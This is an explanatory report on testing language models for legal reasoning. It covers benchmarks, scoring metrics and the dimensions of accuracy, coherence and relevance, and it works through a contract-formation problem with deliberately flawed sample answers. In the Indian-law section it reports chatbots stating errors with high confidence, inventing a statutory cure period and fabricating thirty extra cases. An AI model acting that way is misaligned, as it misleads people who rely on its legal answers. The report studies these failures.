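# Testing language models on legal reasoning: accuracy, coherence and relevance

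## Legal reasoning tasks and how models are tested on them

Lawyers, courts and members of the public use language models to review contracts, draft judgments, explain statutes and answer questions about their rights. Researchers test the models by giving them legal problems and scoring the answers. Some tests only count correct answers, while others also assess whether the reasons support the conclusion and whether the answer addresses the question raised by the facts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* that scoring the result alone is not enough, because a model can reach a legally correct answer through invalid steps and because whether a judgment convinces the public depends largely on the reasoning behind it.

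### Kinds of language model

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training on a very large body of writing adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next word or word fragment well. It answers a question one fragment at a time, usually choosing among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term "large language model" for models that can pick up a new task from the prompt, meaning the instructions and worked examples a user types in. This ability has usually appeared in models with at least a billion parameters.

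Studies of legal reasoning use five labels for these models. A general-purpose model is trained for many uses, not specifically for law, while a law-specialised model has extra training on legal material. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run the model on their own machines. A closed model is available only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

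The labels overlap because they describe a model's purpose, its availability and its way of answering, and a single model has all three. For example, the legal publisher Thomson Reuters (2026) announced Thomson, a proprietary model for legal, tax and regulatory work. According to Constantin (2026), in *Thomson Reuters built its own AI model on Alibaba's Qwen*, the company's technology chief named Qwen, an open-weight family from China, as its base. This specialised, proprietary model therefore began as a general-purpose model that anyone could download. A model's use of reasoning can also vary. *Breaking Bureaucracy* (2026) tested open-weight models on legal document review with and without reasoning.

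*Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests built around the needs of laypeople, divides 17 models into commercial, legal-specialised and general open-weight groups. The commercial group includes DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though their developer published the parameters of both, and the legal-specialised group includes SaulLM-7B, which is also open-weight. Comparing the commercial group with the others therefore does not compare closed models with open ones.

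### What counts as a legal reasoning task

A legal reasoning task requires identifying a legal rule, interpreting it or applying it to facts. American law students learn to set out the analysis in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). Guha and colleagues illustrate the steps with an invented case in which Amy sues a company called BusinessMart in federal court. The court can hear the case only if the two sides are citizens of different states, so it must determine where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The company sells most of its goods in Texas, has its headquarters in California and runs a factory in Florida.

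The issue is where the corporation has its principal place of business. The rule comes from *Hertz Corp. v. Friend*, a 2010 decision in which the Supreme Court defined this as the place where a corporation's senior officers direct and coordinate its activities. Applying the rule means noticing that the chief executive and the board are such officers, and that they work in California. The conclusion is that the principal place of business is in California. A good answer also has to recognise that the Texas sales and the Florida factory are irrelevant under the rule.

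Law students in other legal systems learn a similar method. In Germany, they write in a style that Nagl (2026) translates in *SoK* as "appraisal style". They state each question, define the legal requirements, check whether the facts meet them and reach a result.

LegalBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with scoring rules. Its 162 tasks cover six types of legal reasoning. Four types follow IRAC. The other two, reading legal documents and understanding legal argument, are skills that lawyers use but that don't fit IRAC well.

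| Type of reasoning | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Issue-spotting | Does this post on a legal-advice forum raise a question about public benefits? | 17 |
| Rule-recall | What are the four requirements for certifying a class action in a US federal court? | 5 |
| Rule-conclusion | Alice sells Bob her bike for $50. Does the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law govern the contract? | 12, shared with rule-application |
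| Rule-application | Explain why that body of law governs the sale of the bike. | the same 12 |
| Interpretation | Does this contract clause give one party the right to audit the other's records? | 118 |
| Rhetorical-understanding | Does this sentence from a judicial opinion define a term? | 10 |

The answer to the bike example depends on which law governs the contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, a set of commercial rules in force across the American states, governs sales of movable goods, while the common law, which judges have developed case by case, governs contracts for services and real estate. For rule-conclusion, the prompt supplies the rule and only the final answer counts. For rule-application, the model must also explain its answer, and a grader marks the explanation separately for correctness and analysis. To be correct, the explanation must not misstate the rule or the facts,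 assert the wrong outcome, or contain an error of logic or arithmetic. To pass on analysis, it must draw an inference from the facts. An explanation that only repeats the facts and the rule and concludes that the Code governs can be free of error and still fail on analysis, because it never mentions that a bike is a good.

Legal professionals played a leading role in building the benchmark. Guha and colleagues published a call for tasks in August 2022 and drew on 36 datasets. Some were public, some were new, and others were unreleased data that legal scholars had coded by hand for earlier research. They often had to restructure the data. For instance, they turned a collection of contracts annotated for locating passages in long documents into yes-or-no questions about single clauses.

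These choices limit what the benchmark can measure. The tasks are all in English and lean towards American law and contracts. Each has a single correct answer, so the benchmark leaves out problems on which reasonable lawyers differ. Each task also tests only one type of reasoning, while students in a law exam must carry one set of facts through all four steps. A model could do well on every step in isolation and still fail to produce a coherent full analysis.

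### Three test formats

In a closed test, researchers fix the acceptable answers beforehand, such as yes or no, one of several options, or a label from a list. All but seven of the LegalBench tasks take this form, and 112 of them offer two answers. The obvious score is the share of answers that match the key, but it misleads when what the test looks for is rare. If 10 of 100 clauses grant audit rights, a program that always answers "no" scores 90% without finding any of them.

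Researchers therefore also compute precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose ten clauses grant audit rights, and the model flags eight clauses, six of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, recall is 6/10, and F1 is about 0.67.

Even a closed test can be scored incorrectly, because language models answer in sentences while the answer key contains labels. *A rapid evidence review of evaluation techniques for large language models* (Kelsall, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that most studies extract the label with fixed rules, such as a search for an exact string. These rules mark a correct answer as wrong when its wording is unexpected.

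An open-text test requires prose that applies law to facts. By Nagl's definition, no answer key can list every acceptable text, so somebody has to judge the answers. The grader may be a lawyer, a law student or a model judge (a language model that grades answers). Some graders use only their own judgement. Others use a reference answer (a solution written by an expert), general criteria that apply to any answer, or a rubric (a list of points that an expert has drawn up for that problem). A cheaper method replaces the judge with software that measures how many word sequences the answer shares with the reference answer, usually with ROUGE or BLEU. This method penalises sound answers that use different words. Since 2025, leading legal benchmarks have moved to task-specific rubrics and model judges, though graders, whether human or model, often disagree.

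In a pairwise comparison, the grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, and many such choices together produce a ranking. *SafeLawBench* (2025) contains instructions for such a comparison under three headings: accuracy and factuality, relevance to the question, and language and format. People often find it easier to choose between two answers than to score one. However, the result is relative, so a bad answer can win if the other is worse.

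The same problem can be used in all three formats. For the sale of Alice's bike, a closed test would require a choice between the Code and the common law as the governing law, an open-text test would require the reasons, and a pairwise test would compare two explanations.

### Where the dimensions come from

The habit of scoring text on several named dimensions is older than legal benchmarks. An influential version comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, who collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 summarisation models. Five paid crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

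- Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together. The summary should build from sentence to sentence and not be a heap of related information.
- Consistency is factual agreement with the article. The summary may contain only what the article supports.
- Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including grammar and formatting.
- Relevance is the selection of important content. Raters had instructions to mark down repetition and excess.

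Fabbri and colleagues took the four dimensions from an earlier paper by Kryściński and others, and matched their definition of coherence to guidelines from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of shared evaluations of summarisation systems. One of their examples shows why separate scores are useful. A summary about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover was factually correct but repeated the word "camera" three times in a row. Experts gave it an average of 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency.

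The scheme has to be adapted for law. A rater can check a summary for consistency by comparing it line by line with its one source, but a legal answer has to be right about the law in force as well as about any document in the prompt. Coherence in a news summary is mostly a matter of order and flow, whereas a legal argument can read smoothly and still have a conclusion that its premises do not support.

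The terms also had no settled meaning before lawyers took them up. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) reports a count by Howcroft and others, who found 204 named dimensions of quality in 165 papers on text generation and reduced them to 71 distinct criteria. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021) found that half of what chatbot researchers called coherence was really relevance, consistency or keeping to the context.

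Legal studies also differ in what they count as coherence. *LegalEval-Q* (Li and Wu, 2025) treats it as a quality of the writing, alongside clarity and terminology. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (2026), a study of Vietnamese law, scores "structural coherence", which includes formatting as well as logical flow. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to assessing argument, using a model judge to grade the logical coherence of the reasoning from A to C. But its lowest grade also covers incorrect application of legal provisions, so a mistake of law can lower the coherence score.

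Measures of relevance differ in what lowers the score. Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), in *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, break an answer into single assertions and compute a relevance score that falls when the answer contains irrelevant assertions or omits important ones. Zheng and colleagues measure "content relevance" as the share of the reference answer's key points that appear in the model's answer. An answer that makes every key point and then adds three pages of irrelevant law would therefore get full marks on Zheng and colleagues' measure but a lower score on LeMAJ's.

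### Which dimensions legal studies measure

Four definitions keep apart what these studies sometimes mix:

- Accuracy is whether the conclusion, the rules stated, their application and the sources cited are right.
- Coherence is whether the parts of one answer fit together and its conclusion follows from its reasons.
- Relevance is whether an answer deals with the issues, facts and authorities that bear on the question, and leaves out those that do not.
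- Reliability is how dependably a system gives acceptable answers across repeated runs, rewordings and new cases.

A grader can judge the first three from a single answer but needs many answers to judge reliability, which is a property of the system.

Most published work measures accuracy in some form. Kelsall and colleagues reviewed 140 papers on language models in law, drawn from a database of peer-reviewed research and published since March 2023. Of these, 80.7% use quantitative metrics and 35.7% use qualitative evaluation. F1 is the most common metric, used in about 41% of the papers, followed by recall, accuracy and precision at 30 to 32% each, and then ROUGE at 8.5%. Kelsall and colleagues counted 64 metrics, most of them used in only one paper. Their table lists the metrics used in at least five papers, and none of those measures coherence. Some of the qualitative evaluations may well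 have considered coherence under another name, but the review lists it among the aspects that still need evaluation. Kelsall and colleagues also suspect that the popular metrics shape the research, and that researchers turn legal work into classification because F1 suits it. Of the studies that predict court judgments, 95.8% treated the task as classification.

Zheng and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) compare eleven earlier legal benchmarks by what each one tests.

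| What the benchmark evaluates | Earlier benchmarks, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Semantic consistency | 11 |
| Accuracy | 7 |
| Coverage of key points | 7 |
| Statutory citations | 6 |
| Legal judgments | 6 |
| Completeness of information | 3 |
| Legal language | 2 |
| Structured output | 1 |

The table's criteria suit the benchmark it introduces, which is the only one to meet them all. "Semantic consistency" presumably refers to a match in meaning with the expected answer rather than to coherence, since the eleven include CaseHOLD, a multiple-choice test in which the model writes no argument. No row is labelled coherence. The nearest equivalent is a measure of logical consistency that Zheng and colleagues apply in their own benchmark, using a model to check for contradictions in the facts and the reasoning. It makes up two fifths of a composite score called legal normativity, which also covers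 the accuracy of citations and the use of legal terms.

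## Contract formation as a test problem

Contract formation is the area of law that determines whether two parties have made a binding agreement. Law students usually learn it in their first year, and researchers have tested computer programs on it since the 1980s. It is a good test problem because an answer can be right for the wrong reason, or well argued but wrong.

### The elements of a contract

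A contract at common law needs the following elements, which textbooks group in different ways:

- An offer is a proposal definite enough that a plain "yes" completes the deal. Most advertisements are only invitations to treat, meaning invitations to others to make an offer. But in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893) the English Court of Appeal found an offer in an advertisement that promised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the product.
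- Acceptance is unqualified agreement to the terms of the offer. A reply that changes the terms is a counter-offer, and silence is usually not acceptance.
- Consideration is what each side gives or promises in exchange for the other's promise. A promise to make a gift has none and usually does not bind.
- Intention to create legal relations separates business promises from social ones. English courts presume it in commercial dealings and presume its absence within a family, while American courts rarely treat it as a separate requirement.
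- Certainty means that the terms are clear enough for a court to enforce.
- Capacity is the legal ability to make a contract. Children, and people who cannot understand the transaction, have it only in part or not at all.

The elements of contract formation divide the question of whether a contract was formed into smaller questions that a grader can check in turn. The elements also depend on each other, since nobody can accept an offer that has ended. A grader can therefore often find the exact step where an answer goes wrong.

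Some steps, however, do not follow a fixed rule. Courts interpret words and conduct objectively, according to what a reasonable person in the other party's position would have understood, regardless of what the speaker privately meant. Competent lawyers may disagree about whether such a person would have taken a particular letter as an offer.

Anne Gardner's book *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to Legal Reasoning* (1987) describes a program that analysed offer-and-acceptance problems of the kind found in law exams. Gardner first translated the facts into a formal language. The program then went through the events in order and tried to separate the questions its rules could settle from those on which lawyers could reasonably disagree. A language model reads the letters directly, so a test on contract formation also covers the interpretation that Gardner had to do by hand.

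### Ana and Ben's dispute

Ana, a painter, posts Ben a letter offering to paint his house for $5,000 and saying the offer is open until 10 March. On 3 March Ben asks whether he may pay in instalments, and Ana doesn't answer. On 5 March she posts a revocation, a letter withdrawing the offer. On 6 March Ben, unaware of this, posts a letter accepting her terms as they stand. The revocation arrives on 7 March and the acceptance on 9 March. Do they have a contract, and if so, since when?

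Under traditional common law, Ana and Ben have had a contract since 6 March. Ana's letter names the job, the price and a closing date, so a reasonable reader would take it as an offer. Ben's question would have ended that offer if it had been a counter-offer. In *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), Wrench offered to sell a farm for £1,000, Hyde offered £950, and Wrench refused. Hyde then tried to accept the original price, but the court held that his counter-offer had ended Wrench's offer.

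*Stevenson, Jaques & Co v McLean* (1880) had the opposite outcome. The buyers asked a seller of iron whether he would agree to delivery over two months, and the court treated this as a request for information that left the offer open. Ben's question resembles theirs because he asked about instalments without making them a condition. This comparison is the step most open to argument, since it depends on how Ana should reasonably have read his words. If Ben had written that he would pay only in instalments, the offer would have ended on 3 March.

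Ana could withdraw her offer even though she had promised to keep it open until 10 March. Ben had given nothing in return for that promise, so it lacked consideration and did not bind her. The Court of Appeal reasoned this way in *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), where a seller had promised to hold his offer open until a Friday morning. The Uniform Commercial Code makes an exception for some signed offers by merchants, but only for sales of goods, and painting a house is a service.

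Her revocation came too late, though. A revocation takes effect only when it reaches the other party, as the court held in *Byrne & Co v Van Tienhoven & Co* (1880). In that case, the sellers in Cardiff posted their revocation on 8 October, but the buyers in New York accepted on 11 October, before it arrived, so the contract was binding.

An acceptance sent by post, on the other hand, takes effect on posting. English courts have applied this postal rule since *Adams v Lindsell* (1818). *Henthorn v Fraser* (1892) resembles Ana and Ben's case: a buyer had 14 days to decide whether to purchase some houses, and his posted acceptance crossed with a posted withdrawal. The Court of Appeal enforced the contract, holding that the rule applies where the parties must have expected that the post might be used to accept. Ana had made her offer by post, so Ben could answer by post. An offer can exclude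 the rule by requiring that notice reach the person who made the offer, as the offer in *Holwell Securities Ltd v Hughes* (1974) did, but Ana's letter had no such term.

The remaining elements are easily met. Ana promised to paint and Ben promised to pay, the terms are clear, the deal is commercial, and both are adults. Ben cannot insist on instalments because Ana never agreed to them.

These authorities are English, but the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American case law, adopts the same rules on posting and arrival. Under the Indian Contract Act of 1872 and Malaysia's Contracts Act of 1950, Ben's letter also binds Ana once he has posted it, but he can still withdraw his acceptance until she learns of it.

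Ana and Ben also have a contract under German law, but under different rules and from a different date. Section 145 of the German Civil Code binds people to their offers unless they have excluded this effect, and section 148 allows acceptance up to any deadline they have set. Ana therefore could not withdraw her offer before 10 March. Under section 130, a declaration sent to an absent person takes effect when it reaches them. Ben's acceptance reached Ana on 9 March, within the deadline, so the contract was formed that day.

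| Date | Event | Traditional common law | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 3 March | Offer reaches Ben | Ana may still withdraw | Offer binds Ana until 10 March |
| 3 March | Ben asks about instalments | Offer stays open | Offer stays open |
| 5 March | Ana posts revocation | No effect yet | No effect |
| 6 March | Ben posts acceptance | Contract | No effect yet |
| 7 March | Revocation arrives | Too late | No effect, since the offer binds Ana |
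| 9 March | Acceptance arrives | Contract already exists | Contract |

If the post had lost Ben's letter, there would still be a contract under English law, as the Court of Appeal held in *Household Fire and Carriage Accident Insurance Co v Grant* (1879), but not under German law. A test question about Ana and Ben therefore has to name the governing law, or a grader cannot tell whether 6 March or 9 March is the right answer.

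### Four sample answers

Suppose the question specifies traditional common law. Answer A is right and well reasoned:

> Ana and Ben made a contract on 6 March. Ana's letter was an offer, and Ben's question about instalments was a request for information that left the offer open (*Stevenson, Jaques v McLean*). Ana could withdraw the offer despite her promise to keep it open, because Ben had given nothing for that promise. But a revocation takes effect only on arrival (*Byrne v Van Tienhoven*), and hers arrived on 7 March. Ben had posted his acceptance on 6 March, and an acceptance takes effect on posting where the parties would expect the post to be used (*Henthorn v Fraser*).

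Answer B gives the same result and the same date, but relies on a false rule:

> Ana and Ben made a contract on 6 March. Ben's question did not reject the offer. Ana had promised to keep the offer open until 10 March, which made it irrevocable, so her letter of 5 March had no effect. Ben accepted in time, and an acceptance by post takes effect on posting.

The mistake doesn't change the result on these dates, but it would if Ben had posted his acceptance on 8 March. The revocation would then have reached him first, so there would be no contract, but under the rule in answer B there would still be one. The mistake is also easy to miss because the offer would have been irrevocable under German law.

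Answer C starts from a different false rule and follows it consistently:

> There is no contract. Ana was free to withdraw her offer, because Ben had given nothing to keep it open. A revocation sent by post takes effect when it is posted. Ana posted hers on 5 March, so the offer ended that day. When Ben posted his acceptance on 6 March, there was no longer an offer to accept.

The court in *Byrne* held that revocations do not take effect on posting. This argument depends on the opposite rule, so its conclusion is wrong even though the reasoning has no gap.

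Answer D contains no false statement of law:

> A contract requires offer, acceptance, consideration, intention, certainty and capacity. Consideration need not match the value of what is received, so $5,000 is enough even if the work is worth more. Courts presume an intention to create legal relations in commercial dealings. The terms are certain because the letter identifies the house and the price. Adults are presumed to have capacity, whereas minors can avoid many of their contracts. An acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted. Ana and Ben therefore have a contract.

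Most of Answer D concerns matters that neither Ana nor Ben would dispute. It never mentions the revocation, which is the reason they are arguing, and it gives no date.

A closed test that only required "contract" or "no contract" would pass A, B and D. If it also required the date, D would fail. Somebody has to read the reasons to tell A from B. Whether C is better or worse than D depends on how much weight the grader gives to a sound argument, a true conclusion and attention to the real dispute.

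### ChatGPT and the Malaysian problems

Kang, Qu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of full answers to such problems in *Can ChatGPT Perform Reasoning Using the IRAC Method in Analyzing Legal Scenarios*. They collected 20 problems on Malaysian contract law from textbooks, tutorials and exams, along with 30 on whether someone counts as a dependent child under Australian social security law. About eight of the contract problems concern formation, and the others deal with matters such as agency, exemption clauses and damages. One formation problem includes the question of whether a seller must keep his offer open for seven days, which is the point answer B gets wrong.

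In the first experiment, ChatGPT had to answer each problem with a single word. Its F1 score was 0.44 on the contract problems and 0.67 on the Australian ones. In the second it wrote out its reasoning, and law students graded 20 answers from each area. For each criterion they recorded whether they disagreed, were neutral or agreed that the answer met it. The contract answers received these grades:

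| Criterion | Disagree | Neutral | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Correct and complete references to law | 19 | 0 | 1 |
| Key legal concepts identified | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Reasoning correct and consistent | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| Fluent English | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Under the grading guide, a correct conclusion without an explanation could be graded neutral, so ChatGPT probably reached the right conclusion more than twice. Its prose was almost always fluent, so fluency did not indicate whether its legal analysis was sound.

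These criteria match accuracy, coherence and relevance closely but not exactly. Kang and colleagues call the second criterion "information relevance", although it measures whether the cited statutes and cases are right and complete, which is mostly accuracy. The reasoning criterion combines correctness with consistency, so it would be hard to apply to Answer C, whose reasoning is consistent but starts from a false rule.

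Kang and colleagues also gave ChatGPT increasing amounts of the students' reasoning. When the prompt included most of it, F1 on the contract problems rose to 0.89. This suggests that the model had much more trouble producing the intermediate steps than drawing a conclusion from them, though the last step is easy for anyone who has the rest. Splitting a problem into smaller questions, such as whether an advertisement was an offer, raised the number of contract answers with a fully correct conclusion from two to four, but also raised the number with a wrong one from eight to ten.

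The same group then built a larger set of problems on formation, described in *Bridging Law and Data* (Kang, Qu and colleagues, 2024). Its 54 Malaysian problems cover offer and acceptance, consideration, certainty, capacity and intention. Existing teaching material supplied 24 of them, and ChatGPT drafted the other 30 for lawyers and law students to check. Four students and two junior lawyers wrote the reference answers, mostly as chains of "if ... then" statements. The chains averaged about eleven steps, and each problem took about three hours.

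GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemini were tested on each stage of IRAC separately. The models were weakest at naming the relevant rules, where their F1 scores stayed below 3%. A search engine that used the experts' labels for the legal concepts in each problem reached only 16.3%.

Kang and colleagues (2024) report that giving the models those labels also helped all four split a problem into issues. In an earlier anonymous draft, also called *Bridging Law and Data*, the labels raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.79 to 0.86 but lowered Gemini's from 0.69 to 0.59 and Mistral's from 0.28 to 0.23. The evidence that the labels help every model is therefore weaker than the later version suggests.

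The 2024 paper lists accuracy, coherence and relevance as its criteria for comparing the models but does not score them separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo compared each output, including its own, with the reference answer and gave one grade per stage. The grade for the application stage covered logical structure, completeness and the treatment of counterarguments. All the models in both studies are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

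### Sixty cases under Indian law

John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, ran a newer test on systems that people could use on their phones in early 2026. They gave 60 short cases to ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, the free version of the search engine Perplexity, and Meta AI inside WhatsApp. They took the facts from decided cases, including *Hyde v Wrench*, and removed names, dates and places so that the systems could not recognise the cases. They told each system to act as a "Senior Jurist and Ad Hoc Arbitrator" equal in rank to a judge of India's Supreme Court, and to give a definite verdict, the statute that supports it and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

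| Cases (ten in each group) | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer, acceptance and communication | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Capacity, consent and formation | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Consideration and lawful object | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Discharge, frustration and restitution | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Damages, terms and enforcement | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Specific relief and the 2018 amendments | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Total correct out of 60 | 53 | 46 | 41 |

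In the first three groups, which deal largely with formation, ChatGPT got 29 of 30 cases right, Perplexity 25 and Meta AI 23. All three did worst on the last group, which centres on a 2018 Act that made it easier to obtain specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract instead of paying damages. In one of these cases, a buyer had hired a replacement without warning the seller. The Act requires 30 days' written notice, but Perplexity's answer gave an invented "7-day cure period".

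John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweigh the newer statute. They acknowledge that their test cannot establish this, because they could not see how the systems work internally. The evidence for a drop is also weak. Each group has only ten cases, so ChatGPT's fall from ten to seven is a difference of three answers. One case in the last group, on deadlines in property sales, is a control that does not depend on the 2018 Act.

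The study's main measure is the high-confidence error rate, the share of all 60 cases in which a system was wrong and rated its confidence at 9 or 10. The rate was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Because the denominator includes correct answers, a system can lower its rate by making fewer mistakes, even if its confidence in the remaining ones is unchanged. ChatGPT gave high confidence ratings to 4 of its 7 wrong answers, Perplexity to 9 of 14 and Meta AI to all 19, so Meta AI's ratings gave users no warning of any of its mistakes.

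Average confidence scores ranged only from 8.8 for Perplexity to 9.4 for ChatGPT, the most accurate of the three. John and colleagues note that the prompt may have raised these scores, since it called for a definite ruling from a supreme court judge. The high-confidence error rate also does not fully measure calibration, which would require comparing confidence with accuracy at every confidence level.

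Other features of the design limit what can be concluded from the results. WhatsApp did not show which model Meta AI was using, so nobody can repeat that part of the test exactly. The systems also received the cases in batches, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. After the last case, Meta AI invented 30 more and gave them verdicts, authorities and high confidence scores.

The grading covers only accuracy. In the one rubric that John and colleagues print in full, a pass requires both the right verdict and the right notice period, so an answer like B could fail for its false rule. But the rubric doesn't deduct points for including irrelevant law. Neither the Indian test nor the two Malaysian ones give formation answers separate scores for accuracy, coherence and relevance.

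### Judgements of reasonableness

Without a deadline like Ana's, an offer lapses after a reasonable time, which can be difficult to determine because it depends on the circumstances. An offer to sell fresh fish lapses sooner than an offer to sell a house. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) investigated whether models' judgments of what is reasonable are similar to people's. One of its 25 questions was how many days someone may reasonably take to accept a business contract with no specified deadline. Others concerned building delays, police stops and the notice a landlord should give before entering a flat.

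Patel and colleagues surveyed 500 people, about half of whom gave the reasonable amount and half the ideal amount. They also put the questions about reasonable amounts to 26 models from six developers, 20 times each. The models had to answer with only a number. Because these questions have no single correct answer, the researchers compared the whole range of human answers with the whole range of model answers.

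The models showed no clear tendency to allow more or fewer days for accepting a contract than people did. A randomly chosen model answer had a 51% chance of being higher than a randomly chosen human answer, counting ties as half. The models agreed with each other more than people did, with answers typically two days from the median, compared with three days for people.

Part of that agreement may come from how Patel and colleagues processed the data. They removed extreme values and unusable replies, which left 392 of the 520 model answers to this question, the fewest for any of the 25 questions. They removed far fewer human answers. Removing extreme values narrows the range, so the comparison of typical distances is weaker evidence than it first appears.

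The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the survey's 25 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. Nearly all the models gave 24 hours as reasonable notice from a landlord. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard, which calls for judgement in each case, like a fixed rule. In a contract formation problem, the same tendency could lead a model to give one confident answer where lawyers would see room for argument.

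The models were also more favourable to governments and companies than people were. Their median answer for how long an employer may keep a former employee from working for competitors was 12 months, against 6 for people, and for how long an immigrant may be detained before removal it was 90 days, against 10. Patel and colleagues conclude that the models' typical answers were not wildly different from the human ones on any question, which is hard to reconcile with a ninefold gap. They also found the models somewhat closer to respondents who were white, male, older or more educated, but these differences were small.

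In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) also found similarities between models and people, using a different method. Arbel repeated three published experiments on lay judgement, replacing the participants with models that made nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. One experiment was about interpreting contracts. In another, on negligence, the models, like the human participants, gave more weight to what people normally do than to costs and benefits, contrary to what textbooks teach.

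Resembling ordinary people helps a model with only some of the steps in a formation problem. It may help the model judge how Ana should have understood Ben's question about instalments, but it doesn't help with the postal rule, which few people without legal training would guess.

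## Accuracy: what counts as a correct legal answer

A legal answer can be accurate in its conclusion, the rules it states, how it applies them to the facts, and the authorities it cites. An answer can be right on one of these and wrong on another, so two studies that both report accuracy may have measured different things.

### Conclusion, rule, application and citation

Ana and Ben's dispute, under traditional common law, leaves room for each kind of mistake.

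| What is wrong | Example | How a grader can find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Ana and Ben have no contract. | Compare it with the answer key |
| Rule | A promise to keep an offer open always binds. | Compare it with the law in force |
| Application | A revocation takes effect on arrival, so Ana's letter ended the offer on 5 March. | Compare the reasoning with the facts |
| Citation | *Dickinson v Dodds* decided that a posted revocation takes effect on arrival. | Find the case and read it |

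The application mistake starts from a correct rule but uses the date Ana posted her letter instead of the date it arrived. The citation mistake is harder to catch because the rule is correct and the cited case, *Dickinson*, exists. But nobody in *Dickinson* posted a revocation, and the authority for the rule is *Byrne*. A grader who only checks that the cited cases are real would miss this mistake, and would also miss a real case from the wrong jurisdiction.

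Answer B reaches the right conclusion from a false rule. The error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether Ana has to paint the house. But people use test scores to predict how a model will handle other problems, where the same false rule may lead to a false conclusion.

Tests with few possible conclusions miss many mistakes of this kind. If a model correctly applies the relevant rule in 60 of 100 problems about whether a contract exists and answers the other 40 at random, it will get about 80 conclusions right.

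### The formulas

Suppose a lawyer asks two models to flag the harmful clauses in a set of 100, 10 of which are harmful. Model 1 flags nothing. Model 2 flags 20 clauses, including 8 of the harmful ones.

| Count or measure | Meaning or formula | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | Harmful, flagged | 0 | 8 |
| False positives (FP) | Harmless, flagged | 0 | 12 |
| False negatives (FN) | Harmful, not flagged | 10 | 2 |
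| True negatives (TN) | Harmless, not flagged | 90 | 78 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 90% | 86% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0% | 80% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0 | 0.53 |
| Balanced accuracy | [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] / 2 | 50% | 83% |
| Macro-F1 | Average of F1 for harmful clauses and F1 for harmless ones | 0.47 | 0.73 |

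Plain accuracy ranks the useless model, which flags nothing, first. Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of harmful clauses that a model flags and the share of harmless clauses that it leaves alone, so a model that flags nothing gets 50%, the same as a coin flip would on average. The F1 formula used here is equivalent to the one based on precision and recall, but it still works when a model flags nothing and calculating precision would require dividing by zero.

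F1 depends on how common harmful clauses are. If 50 of the 100 clauses were harmful and Model 2 made errors at the same rates, its precision would rise from 40% to 86% and its F1 from 0.53 to 0.83. F1 scores from different datasets, including those from ContractEval, a benchmark on contract clauses, are therefore not directly comparable.

None of these measures reflects how much harm a mistake does. F1 weights a false alarm and a missed clause equally, although a missed clause may cost the client a great deal of money and a false alarm may only take the lawyer two minutes to read.

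### LEXam: Swiss law exams

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 University of Zurich law exams. The exams come from 116 courses taught between 2016 and 2023 and cover Swiss, European and international law. The benchmark contains 7,537 questions in German or English, 2,841 open and 4,696 multiple-choice. Each open question comes with a model answer from the course, averaging about 250 words.

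Three language models grade the open answers, and the lowest score counts, which limits the advantage a model would gain from a judge that favours its own family. Two of the researchers, both with doctoral-level legal training, refined the grading instructions until the judge followed the structure of the professor's answer and deducted points for invented or incorrect citations. The score combines all four kinds of accuracy, so it does not show which kind a model lacks.

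To check the judge, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts score 50 answers from 0 to 10. The experts' scores differed by 1.95 points on average. The researchers then compared the judge with each expert in turn to see whose score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The judge's score was closer on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert.

GPT-5 had the highest average on the open questions, 70.2 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 67.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 62.9. The small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored lowest, with 10.0. Recurring faults included flawed reasoning and references to incorrect or fictitious authorities. Scores were lower on Swiss law than on international law, and lower in German than in English. The German and English questions come from different exams, so the gap between them may reflect content as well as language.

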